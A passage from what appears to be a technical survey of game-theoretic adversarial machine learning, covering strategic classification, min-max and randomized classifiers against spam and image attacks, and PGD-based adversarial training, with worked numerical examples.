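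The test also drew the attacker's weights from the same prior the learner used, so it measures the value of a correct prior. The learner has to choose the prior carefully, because a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, for example, gives a 16% chance of a negative weight, meaning the attacker would want the prediction to miss his own target. The learner also has to specify the targets zᵢ. The attacker has to predict w because the players move at the same time, and to do that he needs to know the learner's prior.

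### Simulating the attacker's decision

Stackelberg games assume that the defender knows the attacker's utility function, an assumption Naveiro and Ríos Insua call common knowledge. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The defender treats the attack as an uncertain event and estimates its probability by modelling how the attacker decides. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues applied this idea to classification in 2019.

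The learner proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a possible attacker at random, with his own gains, his own costs and his own beliefs about which messages the filter will block.
2. For each spam message x, it finds the change that gives this attacker the highest expected gain.
3. It repeats this many times and records how often x turns into each altered message x′.

These frequencies estimate P(x → x′), the probability that the attacker turns x into x′. The learner then calculates how common x′ will be in future spam,

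P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x → x′) P(x | spam), summed over every possible original x,

and picks the decision with the highest expected payoff. The formula of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every P(x → x′) is 0 or 1.

Suppose one message makes up 30% of spam, and a version disguised by adding the word "agenda" makes up another 1%. A learner that is certain the spammer will add the word expects 31% of spam to be the disguised version and none to be the original, so it lets the original through. If the spammer adds the word in 70% of the simulations, the learner expects 22% of spam to be the disguised version and 9% to be the original, and can still block both.

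The method doesn't require an equilibrium or assume that the attacker knows the learner's model. But the learner needs a distribution over the attacker's beliefs as well as his costs, which is more than the Bayesian game requires. Those beliefs may depend on what he thinks the learner expects, and so on without end, so the learner eventually has to stop and guess. The sum over possible original inputs also has many terms unless the learner limits the number of changes. Game theory remains the more common approach in adversarial machine learning, according to *Advances in Bayesian Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a talk abstract from the Regional Statistics Conference.

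### Applicants who want to be accepted

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) began a separate line of research in which costs are assumed known and the people changing their features merely want a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. The learner publishes a classifier, then each applicant sees it and decides whether to change any features, so this is a Stackelberg game. A positive score now means acceptance, so applicants want high scores, unlike spammers, who want low ones.

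Let u be the value of acceptance and c(x, x′) the cost of changing x into x′. The applicant chooses the x′ that maximises

(u if w·x′ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) − c(x, x′).

An applicant changes x only if the classifier would reject it and moving to some accepted x′ costs less than u. The gain is all or nothing, so a small shift in the classifier can cause an applicant who would have changed nothing to make a large change. The smooth attacker losses in the prediction games rule out such jumps.

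Suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those above 50 will repay a loan. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant. Raising the score costs 0.1 per point and does not affect repayment, so applicants will raise their scores by at most 10 points. If the bank accepts scores of 50 or more, everyone between 40 and 50 moves up to 50, and 10% of its decisions are wrong. If it requires 60, only applicants who started above 50 will qualify, and the bank makes no errors. However, creditworthy applicants who started between 50 and 60 have to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserved.

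With many features, the problem stays this simple if the cost function is separable. The simplest such cost is

c(x, x′) = max(0, v·(x′ − x)),

where v is a list of prices, one per feature. Call v·x an applicant's total. Let r be the lowest total among all the inputs that the classifier accepts. Anyone whose total is above r − u can afford to reach that input, and nobody else can afford to reach any accepted input. Only r matters, so the learner can do no better than a threshold on the total.

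A drawback of separable costs, according to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), is that for any two inputs, the change in at least one direction is free. If a point costs the same on two exams, for example, a student could move ten points from one to the other at no cost. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the learner's best achievable payoff is NP-hard. They also studied a learner that has labelled examples instead of the full distribution of applicants but still knows the cost function.

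Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, reran the spam experiment of Hardt and colleagues. A classifier trained without accounting for strategic changes was 81% accurate on unaltered data but about 54% accurate once senders responded, when guessing would give 50%. Their own method is designed for general convex costs, so the learner can train with the same cost function that governs the responses, though it still has to know that function.

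### A slightly wrong cost function

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) asked what happens when a learner must commit to one classifier and has the cost function slightly wrong. In their model, the cost of changing an input increases with the length of the change, and a matrix sets the weight of each direction.

Their first theorem takes any two different cost matrices and any number ε from 0 to 1/2. There is then a distribution of applicants with these properties:

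- Under each cost, some linear classifier makes no errors.
- Every classifier that is perfect under the first cost has an error rate of ε under the second.
- Every classifier that is perfect under the second cost has an error rate of 1 − ε under the first.

When ε = 1/2, a learner that assumes the wrong one of the two costs may do no better than random guessing, however close the costs are. The proof constructs a distribution that produces this failure, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show how the learner would perform on typical data.

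The second theorem covers a more ordinary case. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance 2m apart. A learner that knows the cost moves its boundary by exactly the distance that applicants can afford, and strategic changes then do no harm. If it misjudges that distance by ε, its error rate rises by

Φ(m/σ) − ½[Φ((m − ε)/σ) + Φ((m + ε)/σ)],

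where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table applies this formula with m = 2, σ = 1, acceptance worth 1 and the same cost in every direction.

| Assumed cost per unit | True cost per unit | Error in the distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 92.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.020 | 10 | 50.0% |

The assumed cost is 25% too high in both of the lower rows. The damage differs because the farthest the attacker will move a feature is 1 divided by its cost, so the same percentage error matters most for features with low costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that slightly misjudging the cost of only the lowest-cost direction can raise the error rate by about a quarter, and that the increase approaches one half as the number of features grows.

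Assuming that changes are easier than they are can also cause errors. Some strategic changes help the learner, because a qualified applicant whom the classifier would otherwise reject can change features to get accepted. A bank that assumes applicants can raise their scores by 20 points would set its threshold at 70. If they can raise them by only 10, the bank rejects qualified applicants who started between 50 and 60.

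### The worst case over a set of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore have the learner specify a set of plausible costs, such as a range for each feature, and minimise the worst-case loss over that set. In the bank example, suppose the most points applicants can add is 5, 10 or 20. The table shows the share of wrong decisions.

| Threshold | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
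| 50 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 62.5 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 70 | 15% | 10% | 0% | 15% |

The min-max threshold is 62.5. It is never perfect, but it has the lowest worst-case error of any threshold.

With many features, the learner's problem is

minimise over w the maximum over all costs in the set of the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + d‖w‖\*)).

Here d is the greatest distance an applicant would move, measured in the norm that defines the cost, and ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. Their product is the most an applicant can raise the score. This term raises every score, which increases the loss on unqualified applicants and reduces it on qualified ones. A similar term in the min-max problems with norm balls lowered every margin.

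For a fixed w, the cost affects this loss only through ‖w‖\*. The average loss is piecewise linear in ‖w‖\*, so an algorithm can find the worst cost in the set by sorting the training examples by where the pieces meet and checking each of these points. This takes time proportional to nd + n log n for n examples with d features.

Finding the best w is harder because the loss on qualified applicants is not convex. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty proportional to d‖w‖\*, where d is again the distance. This makes the objective convex for every possible cost, provided the coefficient is at least the share of qualified applicants. A Euclidean penalty might have to be far larger, because its coefficient depends on the direction in which it costs least to move. The algorithm then alternates between finding the worst cost and taking a step in w. After T rounds, it is within about 1/√T of the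 min-max solution.

The resulting guarantee holds even if the true cost changes over time, as long as it stays inside the set. But the guarantee bounds the error rate by a hinge loss, which can be much higher than the error rate. A wider set is more likely to contain the true cost but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Learning costs from observed replies

A learner that can frequently replace its classifier can also watch how people respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld review several such methods. Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) adapt the perceptron to strategic changes and limit the number of mistakes it makes when, for example, the learner knows the cost only up to a constant factor. Lechner and colleagues (2023) use repeated deployments to work out which changes people can make. Lin and Zrnic (2023) fit a model of the responses in a separate exploration phase and allow for the model being wrong.

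Such guarantees usually limit regret, which is how much the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) shows that regret can stay low even when the number of possible inputs is vast. The learner is uncertain about the attacker's payoffs, but its equilibrium classifiers depend on only a few parameters, which it can learn from feedback. One simulation in the paper is a credit-card fraud game built from public data.

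*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) studies games in general, not classifiers. Its players don't know the prior over types at the start, but learn it over repeated rounds. Each round has at most one equilibrium if, roughly, each player's own action affects its costs more than all its rivals' actions together do.

A method with low regret over many rounds can still have a disastrous first round. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue that this rules out experimenting in areas such as education, financial regulation and epidemic vaccination. An email provider can update its filter more freely, but a spammer who knows the provider is learning from his responses may try to mislead it. Brückner argues that each spam campaign has to cover its own costs, which suggests that few spammers would accept the loss from doing this.

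### When to plan for the worst attacker

Scheffer, who co-wrote the papers on the Nash, Stackelberg and Bayesian games, calls the min-max solution overly pessimistic in his lecture slides on adversarial learning, because real attackers want to reduce their own costs, not to raise the learner's. In the email experiments, the Stackelberg filter that assumed a self-interested attacker clearly beat the worst-case version, which supports his view.

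This objection applies to a worst case over everything an attacker could do. It is weaker against a worst case over costs, where every attacker in the set still follows his own interests. Because it assumes self-interest, min-max over costs gives no protection against someone who will lose money to do harm. Protection against sabotage requires the older kind of min-max classifier, which takes the worst case over everything an attacker could do.

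Whether the learner should average over costs or guard against the worst one depends on how far it trusts its probabilities. In the bank example, the error equals the distance between the threshold and the ideal threshold for the true cost. The bank therefore minimizes its average error by planning for the median number of affordable points, and its worst-case error by planning for the midpoint between the extremes. If 5, 10 and 20 points are equally likely, the median gives a threshold of 60 and an average error of 5%. The midpoint gives a threshold of 62.5, which raises the average error to 5.8% but reduces the largest possible error from 10% to 7.5%. That trade is sensible when the bank can't revise its rule, can't afford one bad year, or has no basis for calling the three cases equally likely.

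## Classifiers that choose at random

A learner can choose at random among several classifiers to make the attacker uncertain about which one it faces, in addition to planning for its own uncertainty about the attacker.

Suppose an email provider has two spam filters. Filter A looks for sales words and misses spam that misspells them. Filter B looks for suspicious links and misses spam that hides its links in an image. A spammer can make only one of these changes to each message. The table shows the provider's loss, which is also the spammer's gain.

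| Filter | Misspell the words | Hide the links |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

If the provider always uses A, a spammer who knows this can get every message through by misspelling his words, and if it always uses B, he can do so by hiding his links. If the provider instead picks A with probability p and B otherwise, misspelling works with probability p and hiding links works with probability 1 − p. The spammer chooses whichever works more often, so the provider does best with p = 1/2, which blocks half of the spam whichever he chooses.

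Such a random choice with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy, while a pure strategy always takes the same action. The spammer may know that the mix is even, but he must not know which filter was drawn for his message. The draw must also be independent of the message. If the provider used A for short messages and B for long ones, the spammer could choose his filter by adding a paragraph. If the provider makes a new draw for each message, an attacker who needs only one success can keep trying. If each copy of a malicious file has an even chance of getting through, at least one of ten copies will get through with probability 99.9%.

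The spammer has to mix as well, because a provider that knew he always misspelled would switch to B. When both mix evenly, neither gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The order of moves also stops mattering: a provider that announces its probabilities first still loses only half the time. This is true of every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If Lᵢⱼ is the loss of classifier i against attack j, the learner solves a linear program:

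minimise v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢLᵢⱼ ≤ v for every attack j, with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this to a table of published attacks and defences for neural networks. The resulting guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. If the spammer found a single change that evaded both A and B, mixing them would not help the provider.

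### Distributions over weight vectors

A linear filter has infinitely many possible weight vectors, so the learner can't list them in a table. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let each player choose the parameters of a probability distribution instead. They extended the Nash game of Brückner and colleagues. In their support vector machine version, the learner chooses an average and a variance for each weight, and the attacker chooses an average and a variance for each feature of each message. Both distributions are normal. The players minimise their expected costs:

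learner: E[(λ/2)‖w‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·x′ᵢ + b))]

attacker: E[(μ/2) Σᵢ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 + yᵢ(w·x′ᵢ + b))].

Here E is the average over both players' draws, and b is a constant that the learner also draws at random and adds to the score.

At least one equilibrium exists if the sets of parameters are closed, bounded and convex, the expected costs are continuous, and each player's expected cost is convex in its own parameters. (A weaker property, quasi-convexity, is enough.) The equilibrium is unique if the costs are also smooth and

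κ_L · κ_A > τ,

where κ_L and κ_A are lower limits on the curvature of the two players' expected costs, and τ is an upper limit on how strongly each player's action affects the other's slope. The players can always meet this condition by increasing λ or μ. Rota Bulò and colleagues chose not to, because a heavily penalised attacker makes only small changes, and a filter trained against him can keep a loose boundary. They also left b out of the regulariser, as ordinary support vector machines do. Their game therefore has an equilibrium but not necessarily only one.

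To calculate the expected hinge loss, they treat the score as normally distributed, which is reasonable when there are many features. If 1 − margin has mean m and standard deviation d, the expected loss is

d·φ(m/d) + m·Φ(m/d),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability of a value below t. A message with a certain margin of 1 has no loss. If the margin has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected loss is 0.20. An extragradient method like the one for the original Nash game then finds the equilibrium.

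The same formula shows that neither player benefits from being random in this game. The expected loss rises with d for every m, because the hinge loss is convex, and variance in the weights also increases the regulariser. Each player's best response therefore always has the smallest variance allowed, which in the experiments was 10⁻⁶ per weight for the learner and 10⁻³ per feature for the attacker. Mixing helped with the two filters because the loss was all or nothing, but here the randomness comes from the minimum variances that the researchers set. It can still affect the filter, since a variance of v in each feature adds v‖w‖² to the variance of the score and so penalises large weights.

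### Tests against an attacker who knows the filter

Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the game on pairs of handwritten digits, on the TREC 2007 emails with 1,000 words as features, and on PDF files with 114 keywords as features. They compared it with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine, and the invariant support vector machine of Teo and colleagues. The attacker knew the classifier and made the most damaging change within a fixed limit, so he did not follow the costs the game assumes. They measured the share of attacks that each classifier detected when it also flagged 1% of legitimate inputs.

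Without an attack, all four classifiers did about equally well on digits and email. Under attack, the randomised classifier matched the Nash classifier at telling 1 from 3 and the invariant classifier at telling 6 from 7. On email, only the randomised and invariant classifiers withstood attacks better than the ordinarily trained one. They also did so on the PDF files, but detected slightly less malware when there was no attack.

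Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the result on email to more even weights, which force a spammer to change more words. Dense classifiers have the same advantage without any random choice, and the variances are so small that it is hard to credit the random draw itself. The researchers leave open how the robustness relates to the use of distributions. They also chose every classifier's settings by its average detection rate under simulated attacks on separate data, so the tuning took account of the kind of attack used in the test, although the game's cost functions did not.

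### When a fixed classifier is good enough

The case for random choice is stronger when the loss counts errors, as it does for the two filters. Most of the later work uses such a loss and allows neural networks and other classifiers with curved boundaries.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a zero-sum game with two classes. The attacker can move each input up to a distance ε, and in one version it loses λ, between 0 and 1, for each input it moves. Without this penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist in which the attacker moves every input towards the boundary, even where this gains nothing, and the learner cannot do better by changing the boundary.

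If the attacker incurs any positive penalty for moving inputs, there is no pure equilibrium. He moves only the inputs that he can get across the boundary, which leaves a strip on each side of it that contains only inputs from the other side. The learner's best response is to swap the labels in these strips, which defeats the attack. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no fixed classifier is robust to every attack. They also prove that, measured by worst-case error minus the attacker's penalty, any fixed classifier does worse than some mix of it with the best response to the attack on it.

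Suppose λ = 0.3 and the learner uses the original classifier 80% of the time. For a correctly classified input near the boundary, an attack used to be worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It now works only 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Inputs slightly farther away can now be attacked through the second classifier, but these attacks work only 20% of the time. Since 0.2 is less than the penalty of 0.3, the attacker does not attempt them. This is why the theorem requires the second classifier's probability to be below λ. The gain on any one input is then also below λ, so the advantage of this mix shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero.

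*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removes the penalty and lets the attacker choose at random too. In its example, half of the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0. The rest have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −1/2, and the other answers +1 only above 1/2. Either classifier alone is wrong on every attacked input. If each is chosen with equal probability, moving an input from 0 to one side fools only one of them, and the error falls to 3/4.

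If the attacker always moved inputs at 0 to the right, the learner could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error to 1/2, so the attacker should pick a side at random. Meunier and colleagues prove that the general game has the same value whichever player commits first, provided that both can randomize and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. An optimal attack always exists. There may be no optimal mix of classifiers, but the learner can get arbitrarily close to the value, so the game always has approximate mixed equilibria.

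In this example, a fixed classifier that always answers −1 does better than the mix. It is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can increase its error. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a random ensemble beats every classifier in the set it draws from. But with two classes and no limit on the permitted classifiers, some fixed classifier always does at least as well as the random ensemble.

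Let p(x) be the probability that a random classifier outputs +1 for input x. Each threshold t then gives a fixed classifier that outputs +1 when p(x) is above t.

- For an input with label +1, let m be the lowest value of p within the attacker's reach. The random classifier's worst-case error is 1 − m. The fixed classifier is wrong if t is at least m, which is true for a share 1 − m of the thresholds between 0 and 1.
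- For an input with label −1, let M be the highest value of p within reach. The random classifier's worst-case error is M. The fixed classifier is wrong if t is below M, which is true for a share M of the thresholds.

The average error of the fixed classifiers over all thresholds equals the random classifier's error, so at least one fixed classifier is no worse than the random one. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, thresholds below 1/2 give an error of 1, and higher thresholds, which produce the classifier that always answers −1, give an error of 1/2. The average is 3/4, which is also the random classifier's error.

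This result doesn't contradict the one with a penalty for attacking, because it assumes an attacker who takes the worst input within reach without penalty, whereas the attacker of Pinot and colleagues doesn't attack when his chance of success is too low. It also doesn't apply to a learner that has only filters A and B, since the better fixed classifier may be one that the learner cannot build. Random choice can also be optimal with two classes when attackers have their own payoffs, as in the model of Roussillon and Loiseau, where the learner's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random among threshold classifiers.

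### Three or more classes

With three classes, a random classifier can have a lower error than every fixed one, even if the learner can use any classifier. Suppose there are three equally common images: a cat, a dog and a fox. The attacker can alter any two of them into the same image, but can't do this with all three. A fixed classifier has to give each shared image one label. To always get the cat right, it must answer "cat" for both the cat-dog image and the cat-fox image, and the attacker can then make it misclassify the dog and the fox. It can therefore protect at most one animal, so its error is at least 2/3. A random classifier can give each shared image either of its two labels with equal probability. It is then right half the time on every animal, so its error is 1/2.

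*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends this example to K classes. The best fixed classifier has an error of 1 − 1/K, and the best random one still has 1/2. With ten classes the errors are 90% and 50%, and the difference approaches one half as K grows.

Their general method builds on the work of Dai and colleagues in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023). It applies when there are finitely many possible inputs. Let ωᵢ be the probability of example i and qᵢ the chance that the classifier gets it right under attack. The highest possible accuracy of a random classifier is the

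maximum of Σᵢ ωᵢqᵢ, where every qᵢ is between 0 and 1, and the qᵢ add up to at most 1 in every group of differently labelled examples that the attacker can make identical.

This is a linear program. For a fixed classifier, every qᵢ must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem much harder to solve. Fractional values can help the learner here, although allowing fractional deletions in FDROP made no difference to the attacker.

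Random classifiers can help only if the conflicts between examples have one of two structures. The first is a group like the three animals, in which the attacker can make any pair identical but not the whole group. The second is a ring with an odd number of examples, at least five, in which the attacker can confuse each example only with its two neighbours. The reverse pattern, in which he can confuse each example with all the others except its neighbours, also counts as the second structure. In a ring of five equally likely examples, a fixed classifier can protect only two, which must not be neighbours, so its error is 3/5. A random classifier can reduce the error to 1/2.

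Neither structure can occur with two classes, because conflicts then link only examples with opposite labels. Every ring therefore has an even number of members, and no three examples all conflict with each other. The first structure is also impossible when the attacker has a separate limit on each feature, as in most tests on images. The inputs the attacker can reach from each example then form a box, and if every two boxes overlap, they all share a point.

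Having one of these structures does not guarantee a benefit from random choice, because the benefit also depends on how common each example is. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues prove that checking whether random choice helps by at least a given amount is computationally hard. They do not measure the benefit on real images.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, calculate the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier that gives each input a list of label probabilities. For a finite dataset this is a convex problem, and its solution is a lower limit on the worst-case loss of every neural network. Their method covers the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for neural networks, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. This loss is convex, so averaging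 the probabilities of several networks does at least as well as picking one network at random. The same is true of the hinge loss, but picking at random can do better when the loss is the number of errors.

When every such classifier is allowed, a best classifier and an optimal attack both exist under mild conditions on the attacker's costs, according to Kim and Kwon (2026) in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*. Meunier and colleagues could guarantee only approximate equilibria for a given family of classifiers, such as neural networks of one design. Kim and Kwon also prove, under further conditions, that the best classifier is unique for two classes and that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes.

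### Random ensembles of neural networks

Pinot and colleagues also turned their theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training. It trains one network on attacked images and then trains a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. For each new image, the learner uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The mix was right on 55% of the attacked images, compared with 42% for a single network trained on attacked images. Without an attack, the mix was right on 80% of the images and the single network on 83%.

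The 55% is too high to be a worst case. An attacker could ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the single network in the comparison, this attack lowers its accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network were then right every time, the mix would be right on only 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 54% of the images. The attack in the test was therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

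Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trace the problem to the attack used in the test, projected gradient descent. This attack takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Against a mix of two networks, it raises their average loss. This can produce an image that lies halfway between two successful attacks and fools neither network.

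Suppose an input at (0.8, 0.8) has label +1, and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. The defender chooses with equal probability between two linear classifiers, one that uses the first feature as its score and one that uses the second. Lowering the first feature by 1, to −0.2, fools the first classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time, and the average logistic loss is 0.58. Lowering both features by 0.71, to 0.09, gives a higher average loss of 0.65, but both classifiers still label the input correctly. A test that uses the attack with the highest average loss would therefore report 100% accuracy, when the true worst case is 50%.

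Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. It adds a step aimed at the current classifier and keeps the result only if the expected accuracy of the mix does not rise. For linear classifiers, they prove that if every classifier is right on the original input and a successful attack exists, their method finds one. They applied a version of it to mixes of two networks on CIFAR-10, and for all five network designs they tested, the mix did worse than a single network trained on attacked images.

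The second network may be the weak point. It was trained in the ordinary way except that its images were altered, and in tests by Pinot and colleagues, ordinary training on the original images gave networks with 0% accuracy under attack. If the attacker can fool the second network with a small part of his budget, he can use most of the rest on the first. The theorem assumes an exact best response to an exact attack, but the training method only approximates both, so the failure of these ensembles does not refute the theorem. Dbouk and Shanbhag call for better ways to train such ensembles.

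### What secrecy is worth

The value of a random draw depends on keeping its result secret. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum estimate the value of that secrecy for image classifiers. Their attacker has no access to the learner's model, so he alters each image to fool a model of his own and hopes that the result also fools the learner's. Each player uses either an ordinary model or a defended one, built to resist attacks.

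Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker generally did best when his own model and the target were both defended or both ordinary. The table shows the average percentage of images that the target misclassified under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

| Attacker's own model | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
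|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended target makes fewer errors whichever model the attacker uses. The learner therefore always defends, the attacker uses a defended model, and the error is 29.47%. Fenaux and colleagues call this figure the loss of accuracy, but it includes the 12.28% of images that defended models misclassify without any attack.

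On ImageNet, neither target is always better, so the learner mixes. Let q be the probability that it uses the ordinary model. The attacker is indifferent between his two models when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q = 21.53% and an error of 36.07%. If the learner has to reveal which model is in use, its best choice is to defend every time, and the error is 36.41%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

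Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit of secrecy falls to zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These are small differences between averages over particular collections of models, and the ImageNet averages include only 17 defended models.

The study compares a hidden choice of model with a public one, but it does not allow the learner to randomize when the choice is public. If the learner could publish the 21.53% probability and hide only which model was drawn, the error would still be 36.07%. Revealing which model will process a given image hurts the learner, but explaining its policy does not. An attacker who knew that the ordinary model was in use could raise the error on ImageNet to 58.16%.

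The game also assumes that every image is under attack. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the ordinary models are wrong 24.22% of the time and the defended ones 28.34%, so using an ordinary model for 21.53% of images would also lower the error rate on unaltered photographs by 0.89 percentage points. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) analyses a game in which the attacker also decides how often to attack. When its equilibrium is fully mixed, the defender mixes its classifiers so that the attacker does equally well on average whether or not it attacks. The attacker attacks just often enough that the defender does equally well on average with any of the classifiers.

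In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, the model on which the attacker prepared the attack had a much larger effect than secrecy. Earlier benchmarks had used only attacks prepared on ordinary models. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best such attack added 4.61 points of error, while the best attack prepared on a defended model added 17.19.

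## Adversarial training of neural networks as a min-max game

The robust networks in the random ensembles came from adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs that a simulated attacker has altered. The method got its standard form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They applied the min-max problem from robust support vector machines to neural networks:

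minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where no entry of δᵢ is larger than ε in size.

Here w contains all the network's weights, which can number in the millions. δᵢ is the change to input i, and ℓ is usually the cross-entropy loss. The features of an image are colour values from 0 to 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255, as in the tests of random ensembles, lets each value change by up to 8, which people hardly notice.

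### One training step

A linear classifier has a formula for the worst change within a norm ball, but a neural network does not. It passes the input through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The learner therefore searches for a damaging change with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Pinot and colleagues used in their tests. For a small batch of images, one training step works as follows:

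1. Change every colour value by a random amount within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each colour value, and move each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run k times.
5. Calculate the slope of the loss with respect to w, holding the altered images fixed, and change w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

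Steps 2 and 3 together are

x′ ← Π[x′ + α · sign(slope of ℓ with respect to x′)],

where Π moves the values back within the limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used k = 7, α = 2 and ε = 8. Suppose a colour value is 100, the random start puts it at 97, and raising it always raises the loss. It then goes through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, stops at 108, and stays there in the last round.

Each round of the attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with seven rounds therefore takes about eight times as long as ordinary training.

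Mądry and colleagues compared two copies of a wide network. The ordinarily trained copy classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 3.5% after a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained copy classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. Network size also mattered, as some small networks that could learn the task by ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

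### What Danskin's theorem justifies

The worst-case losses of linear classifiers are convex because the score is linear in w. Even a very simple network lacks this property. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. The weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same scores, and an input of 1 with label +1 has a logistic loss of 0.31 under both. At the midpoint, (0, 0), the loss is 0.69. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex, and gradient steps may lead to weights that are only locally best.

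Step 5 also needs justification, because it treats the attack as fixed although the worst attack changes with w. In the Stackelberg game with one spam message, ignoring this effect gave the Nash weight instead of the Stackelberg weight. In a min-max problem, the learner can ignore it if the loss is smooth in w and exactly one change δ\* is worst for the current w. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of the worst-case loss then equals the slope of the ordinary loss at x + δ\*.

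Mądry and colleagues also stated that if several changes to an input tie for worst, the learner can use any of them. They showed that moving the weights w up the slope of the loss for one of these changes raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gave a counterexample. A case with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose both weights are currently 0, and that near this point attack A causes a loss of 1 + a + 2b and attack B a loss of 1 + a − 2b. The attacks tie, since each causes a loss of 1. A learner that trains only against A moves to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2, which lowers the loss from A to 0.5 but raises the loss from B to 1.3. Lowering only a would have reduced both losses.

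Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that takes several of the worst attacks into account. It improved robustness faster early in training for some networks, but PGD training still did better on networks with two common components, ReLU units and batch normalisation. They say current theory cannot explain this. In the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) remarks that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

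The theorem also requires the worst allowed change to the input, which PGD may not find. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that using a different change can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. With the hinge loss, for example, this happens when PGD finds a change that leaves the margin above 1, although another change would make it negative.

### Weak attacks and false robustness

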